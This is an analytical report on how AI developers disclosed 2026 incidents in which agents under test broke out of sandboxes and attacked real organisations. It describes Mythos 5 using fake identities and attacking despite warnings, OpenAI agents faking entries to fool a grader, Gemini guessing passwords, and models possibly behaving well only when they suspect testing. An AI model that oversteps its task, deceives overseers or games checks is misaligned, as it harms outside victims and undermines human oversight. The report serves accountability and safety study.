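Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026).

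AISI published its own analysis the same day, though it was not wholly independent because the two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work, inserting up to 16 signs that the developer was a real person. With about four of these signs, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm and was outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

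The researchers then listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them when asked whether the developer was real. One was that the developer must be an AI because there was a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested. They all supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas honest confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

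This supports Anthropic's September diagnosis, but AISI was less sure that newer models had improved. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 in none. (Anthropic's own simulation in September, which counted a wider range of harmful actions, had found 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.) In only 2% of samples, Mythos 5 had considered that it might be in an alignment test, while newer Claude models did so far more often. The newer models may behave well because they have better values or because they suspect they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which had given its training more credit for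 the improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no chance to find problems in Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to AISI first, and that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The October study shows that AISI got access after the release.

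### What Anthropic promised

The table applies the four questions to the main commitments. Those from August were mostly changes that Anthropic said it had already made.

| Commitment | Specific? | Could outsiders check? | Evidence it was done | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July 30:** release the Mythos 5 transcript within a week | Yes | Yes | Yes, but apparently almost five weeks late | Does not apply |
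| Arrange a review by METR | Partly, no date | Yes | Agreement signed by September 9, outcome not established | Does not apply |
| Expand monitoring and check testing partners more rigorously | No | No | Anthropic gave details on August 31 | Not established |
| **August 31:** automatically block attempts to escape a test | Yes | No | Anthropic's word only | Not established |
| Have partners seal test environments and verify them before each test | Yes | Only the partners | Anthropic's word only | Not established |
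| **September 9:** assess the British transcripts | Yes, but no date | Yes | Yes, October 23 | Does not apply |
| Test new models on scenarios based on the incidents | Mostly | Only through published results | Not established for later models | Not established |
| Regularly publish findings about model behaviour | Partly, no date | Yes | Not established | Does not apply |
| Stop trading alignment for usability in more powerful models | No | No | Not established | Not established |

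Anthropic's September report presents the transcript as a new release, so Anthropic appears to have kept its first promise late. The British incident doesn't count as a recurrence because it happened between July 25 and July 28, before Anthropic had promised anything.

Sealing the test environment works whatever the model believes. Anthropic also told partners to state in every prompt what a model may and may not touch. In July it had thought clearer prompts would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but the replays suggest they are a weaker fix than sealing the environment. A reminder of the rules made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would soon be more than three turns back. Such an instruction might still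 prevent an attack from beginning, but the replays didn't test that.

Readers depend mostly on Anthropic's system cards for later evidence about the models. According to the September report, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 showed that newer models still sometimes reasoned in a biased way, though significantly less often than older ones. Results like these are open to the same doubt about whether models recognise when they are being tested.

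METR's terms are more generous than those OpenAI gave its investigators, who had six days on site. METR has eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's freedom to publish will matter as much as its access. In a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say that it had been redacted.

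### Self-correction or a milder first story

The September report shows several signs of honest self-correction. In it, Anthropic restated the claim it was withdrawing, explained why that claim was wrong, and published experiments that made its model look worse. Microsoft, by contrast, left a known error online for months while a government board pressed it for a correction.

However, Anthropic's correction was partly prompted by outside scrutiny. AISI had already published its account of Mythos 5, and METR was about to read the transcripts and might well have rejected the July diagnosis. A company that expects others to contradict it has good reason to correct itself first. The revision is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's character, but stronger evidence that arranging an outside review can improve a company's account before the reviewers publish anything.

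The less favourable reading is that Anthropic published the milder version when it would help the company most. The July post came nine days after OpenAI's and listed four ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that they were mainly operational. Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest why a company might prefer that description. Anthropic blamed its desire to disclose quickly, which explains the missed fourth case reasonably well but is a weaker excuse for the diagnosis. The July post already contained Mythos 5's own doubts, and AISI worked just as fast and left the question open.

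It is harder to say whether the first account shaped the coverage. ITPro, which published Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, also ran a headline that traced incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, much as Anthropic's July account would suggest. But The Record wrote that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported both the model's part in the British incident and Anthropic's newer test results. Settling the question would take a systematic comparison of coverage before and after September 9.

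Some outsiders distrusted the whole series of disclosures. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recorded theories in August that the tests were marketing, or an attempt to escape accountability for harm. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea of a conspiracy and didn't believe the companies were setting their models up to fail, although he thought OpenAI had tried to turn its incident into a publicity success. His view fits Anthropic's conduct fairly well, since a company can report a real failure and still choose the explanation that suits it best.

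## How many AI incidents are published, and by whom

OpenAI left the German wiki out of its report on Hugging Face, and Anthropic overlooked one of its four intrusions until staff were gathering transcripts for outside investigators. Nobody knows how many other failures AI developers have missed or kept private. Some of the best evidence comes from METR, which collected incidents from four developers, and from a fault at one testing firm that affected three of those developers.

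### METR's 44 incidents

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which asked whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start operating without human permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also collected cases in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intentions, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or faking results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them, from these sources:

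| Source | Incidents | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Yes |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Yes |
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 | No |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 | No |

METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents and included all 24 that the documents described in enough detail. None of the 24 came from Google or Meta. The companies supplied only two of the unpublished incidents.

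Of the incidents METR counted, 55% were public. Its testers had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, but kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. If METR had counted them all, the public share would have been at most 19%, so the 55% figure doesn't show that developers publish about half of their incidents.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in a collection like this. METR also warned that companies might have failed to report or notice much worse incidents. When the report came out in May, Anthropic's fourth intrusion had already gone unnoticed for months.

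### What Meta and Google said about their intrusions

Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's test environments, had also left the internet connection open in tests of Meta's and Google's models. It says it notified all the affected developers in late July. The three companies therefore learned of much the same fault at about the same time, so we can compare their responses.

Anthropic published its account on July 30. The Information revealed Meta's intrusion on August 5 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it the same day. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The Information's sources, rather than Meta, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said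 it had altered the victim's systems.

In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, NPR reporter Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". Two days after the statement appeared, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions. She asked when Meta had detected the intrusion and warned the victim, whether anyone had been watching the test, whether the model's task was solvable, and whether a Meta model had done this before. A full postmortem would normally answer most of these questions.

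A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the company would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta gave no date, but anyone could check whether it had kept the promise. By early December there was no sign of a retrospective.

Google's incidents took longer to become public. Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, but The Wall Street Journal broke the news only on September 18. In one case, Irregular had asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. In the other two, it used login details it found in a public repository. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Irregular informed Google in late July, at least seven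 weeks before the news broke, but Google didn't go public then and still hadn't named the victims or the model.

According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google's security chief for engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had stopped each time it realised the company was real, that Google had made sure the victims knew, and that Irregular had changed its testing. Anthropic had made a similar claim in July about when its research model stopped, but the model seldom stopped so promptly in replays. Google may have run such replays too, but its reported statement didn't mention any, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini stops reliably or did so by luck.

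In Google's defence, it had dealt with the victims, and a post would have added little about the fault in the test environments, which Anthropic had already made public. But readers would have learned something about Gemini from it, and they would have known in July that the problem extended to a third developer.

The table shows how the public learned of these intrusions and OpenAI's.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who made it public |
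|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth organisation | January | September 9 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | September 4 | Reuters, after volunteers found it |
| Meta, one company | Not disclosed | August 5 | The Information |
| Google, three companies | May | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |

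All of these cases had a victim outside the company, and in most, a testing firm or other outsiders knew about the incident. Failures that stay inside a company usually have no outside victims or witnesses. OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems in July, and the public knows this only because OpenAI included it in its report on Hugging Face. A commentary on LessWrong, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, therefore called it "highly fortunate" that the agents had hacked another company.

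### Why the more open company looks worse

Suppose two AI companies each have 40 serious failures in a year, and one publishes 20 of them while the other publishes four. A customer who compares the public records will think the more open company fails five times as often.

Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. If the secretive company halves its failures to 20 the next year and starts publishing half of them, its published total rises from four to ten, so its record looks two and a half times worse even though it has become safer and more honest. A company that expects readers to make this mistake has one more reason not to publish its failures.

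A second source of information can correct for the difference. Suppose independent researchers discover ten of each company's 40 failures. The open company had already published five of its ten, and the secretive company had published one. This suggests that the open company publishes 50% of its failures and the secretive company publishes 10%. Dividing the published totals by those shares (20 ÷ 0.5 and 4 ÷ 0.1) gives 40 failures for each. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

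The method works only if what the researchers find is unrelated to what the company chooses to publish. Dye's argument suggests that companies will mostly publish what outsiders would have noticed anyway. If the ten failures the researchers found include all four that the secretive company published, they will estimate that it had only ten failures and published 40% of them, leaving out the other 30.

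Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents in METR's collection, which could mean that Claude misbehaves more than other models or that Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehavior. METR's own tests could serve as a second source for telling these explanations apart, but only if METR counted every case, not just the interesting ones.

A company can also make its incident count more informative by saying how many test runs it searched. Anthropic reported in July that it had found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The search missed a case, but readers still learn more from that figure than from "three incidents" alone. Meta and Google gave no comparable figure in their reported statements.

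### Grading companies on what they publish

Several organisations compare AI developers by reading their policies and reports. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In late 2025, it gathered evidence on how developers report serious incidents and found no published framework for doing so at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For three Chinese developers, it mainly cited duties under Chinese law.

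A company without a published framework may still have an internal one. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with thresholds for escalating an incident. It also said it had used its ability to withdraw a model after an update made GPT-4o flatter users.

The same evidence includes reports about other people's wrongdoing. OpenAI published eight between February 2024 and October 2025 on propagandists, hackers and others who had misused its models, and Anthropic published two in 2025. These reports are useful, but they are easier to write than a postmortem because they show the company catching someone else's wrongdoing.

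For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also sent out a survey, which four of the companies didn't answer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives these grades for information sharing, a category of ten indicators:

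| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The intrusions that became public over the next two months were a rough test of these grades. Anthropic had the highest grade and was the only one of the four American developers involved to reveal its intrusions before anyone else did. But Google DeepMind scored far above Meta, and both Google and Meta said nothing publicly until a newspaper or website had reported their intrusions. Only Meta then promised a fuller account. This suggests that a company's published policies are a poor guide to what it will do when it has something embarrassing to report, though one episode can't discredit an index that covers much more than incidents.

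For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that writes guidance for AI developers, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading organisations and "limited" among the rest. It found that companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society, and that the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are. A company could therefore improve its rating by publishing more without anyone learning what share of its failures it had published.

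### Databases built from news reports

Public incident databases appear not to rely on companies' own documents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 55% rise could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more press interest.

These databases depend heavily on what journalists find. The AI Incident Database (2026) built its entry on Meta's intrusion from three reports and dated it August 5, the day the news broke. Anyone using that date to measure how quickly companies disclose failures would conclude that this one became public the day it happened.

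The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with summaries written by AI. It has at least two entries for Meta's intrusion, which differ on the harm. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the victim's systems, which the monitor classed as harm to property. The monitor can therefore count one event twice, and it misses internal failures that no journalist hears about.

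Researchers at MIT use language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by severity and type of harm. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. This could make the classifications more reliable, but it can't add incidents that are missing from the database.

Near misses are probably the largest gap in the public record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect them alongside accidents. But an AI agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails is unlikely to make the news. METR wants companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators could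 then at least compare the total in the log with what the company had published.

### What developers tell each other in private

Some information that never reaches the public does reach competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Forum has tried this out among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

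- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a way to get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as someone trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously.

Companies can use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or monitoring. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but doesn't describe or count them.

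Private sharing can prevent accidents. United's warning might have saved the TWA flight near Dulles if it had reached the crew. AI developers could avoid similar failures by telling each other about an escape route as soon as they find one. But forum members can only share problems they know about. Irregular's faulty test environments affected three members for months, and sharing couldn't have helped until somebody noticed the faults.

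The Forum also wants information sharing to stay separate from reporting to governments. It argues that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report, and it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It is probably right that this encourages candour, and much the same reasoning led the FAA to have NASA collect pilots' reports.

It also means the arrangement provides very little accountability. Other members may be able to ask a company hard questions, but the permitted uses don't include publicly criticising its conduct or reporting it to a regulator. INPO also kept its findings private, but it inspected and rated its members. The Forum's brief mentions nothing similar, and no penalty for a member that shares nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other members in May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet.

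## What regulators, courts and outside evaluators did after disclosure

AI developers choose what to share through the Frontier Model Forum, but they have far less choice about answering a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI on September 30, 2026, and sued the company on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

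If that is right, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it admitted to the state, and nobody could have learned this from its postmortems. But both totals depend on what counts as losing control. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving, so a looser definition could make the published share tiny.

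Bovens's definition requires a forum that can question a company, judge it and impose consequences. By early December 2026, public bodies in America and Europe had asked OpenAI and Anthropic many questions about intrusions by the companies' agents, but none was known to have imposed a penalty.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

Within two weeks of OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, had told the company to preserve its evidence (Mack (2026), *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama opened an investigation on August 24 and sent a subpoena (Gold (2026), *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June. On September 28, it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'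 Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's suit goes furthest in disputing OpenAI's description of the intrusion. In July, OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", which implies that it was hard to foresee. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also objects to OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the attack.

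The state's version isn't neutral either, since plaintiffs also select facts. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, staff made the connection while following up an alert about OpenAI's own systems. In a lawsuit, though, each side can demand the other's documents, which readers of a blog post can't do.

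California has sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for every person the company misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

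A court order might matter more than the money. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI has already promised to cut its riskiest tests off from the internet, but outsiders have only its word that it has done so. If a judge ordered the same measure, OpenAI would probably have to prove to the court that it had complied, and breaking the promise would have legal consequences.

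OpenAI has used its postmortems in its defence. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He added that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Bonta's account of OpenAI's cooperation is very different, as the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

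### A lawsuit built on the postmortem

A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on September 29. According to Bot Mutiny, much of LASST's account of the intrusion comes from the reports that OpenAI and METR each published on August 26. LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents recognised the attack as "out of scope and unethical".

Companies' lawyers worry that postmortems will be used as evidence against them. LASST has to show that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the break-in, and it alleges that staff or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz. OpenAI's most candid admission, that its staff identified the agents' message board in June and advised that the test could continue, might support that claim.

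A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This limits how OpenAI can use its claim that its agents acted on their own as a defence in court, though the claim may well be true and the company can still make it publicly.

LASST's lawsuit seeks an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through agents. It does not seek damages. OpenAI told CNBC that the suit is "completely without merit", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

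The case could fail before a court considers what OpenAI did. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it hasn't joined the suit, so LASST must show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. If victims in the AI industry won't sue developers, private lawsuits won't reliably hold developers accountable, however much their postmortems reveal.

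### What American law required OpenAI to report

Three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 was the only one in force in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Fines reach $1 million per violation. New York will give developers 72 hours to report and can also fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly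 independent audits of large developers, from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the definition may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition's four categories, three of which require actual harm. That harm ranges from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The intrusion physically injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

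The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident must also satisfy two more conditions:

- It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's test arguably met the evaluation condition. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the deception condition, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. They thought the catastrophe condition was the hardest to satisfy.

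METR's August 26 report strengthened the case for deception with evidence of faked entries and of agents trying to fool the automated grader. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that a grader isn't a safety control and that no tampering had reached the company's monitors. But the evidence needed to decide whether OpenAI had to file a report came out only because the company had voluntarily let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena had objected to the laws because it makes little sense to require such information before anyone has to report, when reports are supposed to produce it.

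Anthropic's intrusions are even less likely to qualify because the company found no attempt to conceal them. Mythos 5 did hide its actions in the British test, but it was deceiving an outside software developer rather than Anthropic.

California might not have learned much about the Hugging Face incident from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that a report needs little more than a date and a brief summary. OpenAI's first post already contained more than that. A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for the German wiki and for any of the 80 incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public.

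### The European inquiries

EU law already gives a regulator the powers that Bovens had in mind. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and to track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents or access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

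The Commission first acted on August 26, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions. Both companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

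The European Commission reportedly wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. This is the closest a regulator has come to judging these companies' voluntary accounts, but it comes from a news report rather than an announcement, and the documents the Commission saw may have differed from the public postmortems. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin on October 14 that the AI Office's requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

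Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that this was a laboratory test that went wrong, and the Commission could answer that much of the test took place on Hugging Face's servers. Officials might also avoid the dispute by treating the intrusions as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

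Arnold and Llerena point out that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than the public ones, and may run with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure what its models could do. Accidents may be most likely in such tests, and the Act will have the least force there if its research exemption covers them.

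On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The reported investigations would put Anthropic in the same position as OpenAI, although Anthropic had looked for its own intrusions and announced most of them before anyone else did. The report didn't name Google, which had kept quiet about Gemini's intrusions, as a target. The Commission may have good reasons for its choice and may be questioning Google privately, but from the outside, publishing an account appears to have made an investigation more likely.

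Europe's reporting system is also largely invisible to the public. The code of practice that accompanies the Act gives its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's report on the German wiki met that deadline, or whether the Commission thought the deadline applied.

### The White House accord

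The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, the same day LASST sued, companies signed one set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. (The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence.") On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

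The deadline for hiring auditors is a specific commitment, and outsiders can partly check it by seeing whether each company names one. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. What those standards cover will probably matter more than who the auditors are. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team without checking whether the team can stop a test, much as Responsible Care's auditors certified management systems rather than results.

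### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside researchers more access and more freedom to publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the work, so readers couldn't know what METR would have written without that requirement.

Anthropic announced much better terms on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models.

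| Review | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Before release, under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Six days on site, seven agreed questions | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with access similar to employees' | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
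| Four groups at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each group | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger than OpenAI's, mainly because staff with general access can come across problems that would fall outside an agreed scope, as the German wiki did. But OpenAI has brought in four groups with different expertise, so it is less likely to depend on one group's goodwill. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

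The right to redact can weaken a report almost as much as a veto, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. But METR could still say that evidence was missing, so readers could give its conclusions less weight.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks, but METR has less authority. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can't order changes, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can decline to renew the agreement. METR can publish its findings, though, while examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential. Outside evaluators make a company's claims easier to verify, but they rely on others to act on what they find.

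It is hard to say how far outside pressure produced these arrangements. OpenAI announced its evaluators on the day California sued (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Negotiating with four organisations must have taken much longer than a day, so the suit itself can't have been the cause. The subpoena in September, the European questions about outside evaluation and the criticism of the Hugging Face investigation could all have sped up the negotiations.

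### What investigators would need

Before any of these incidents, researchers had begun working out what a proper investigation requires. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an agent can go wrong because of how its developer built and trained it, the situation it was in, or a mistake in its own reasoning. To distinguish these causes, investigators need logs of what the agent did, access to the system and documents about it, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers would have to keep all this and hand it over on request.

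Access to the model was particularly important. Anthropic's replays discredited its own July explanation, but METR and Redwood could not run a similar check on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Investigators also need the power to choose their own questions. Arnold and Llerena listed what the public should learn about the Hugging Face attack, including how OpenAI had detected it, whether similar incidents had happened before, and which safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. OpenAI answered much of this in its August report, but no independent party has checked its claims about safeguards.

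METR wants independent inquiries into the worst incidents, but under voluntary arrangements the developer still decides which incidents qualify and whom to invite to investigate. The accident board in Senator Markey's bill could subpoena witnesses and would not need the developer's invitation. The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that such a body would also need protection from whoever is in office.

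Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, so a board might work best alongside a regulator that does impose penalties. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for reporting but keep routine reports light and let companies combine and anonymise them. They would apply the most demanding requirements only to the worst incidents. They also want officials to share what they learn with people who can act on it. Some state laws restrict that sharing, even though a report won't prevent the next incident if it stays in a state office with no expertise in AI.

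### Whether the inquiries silenced anyone

The usual objection to penalties is that they will silence even companies that mean to keep their promises, as the legal cost did in the earlier signalling example. The second half of 2026 is a rough test of this because both OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to expect legal trouble by August.

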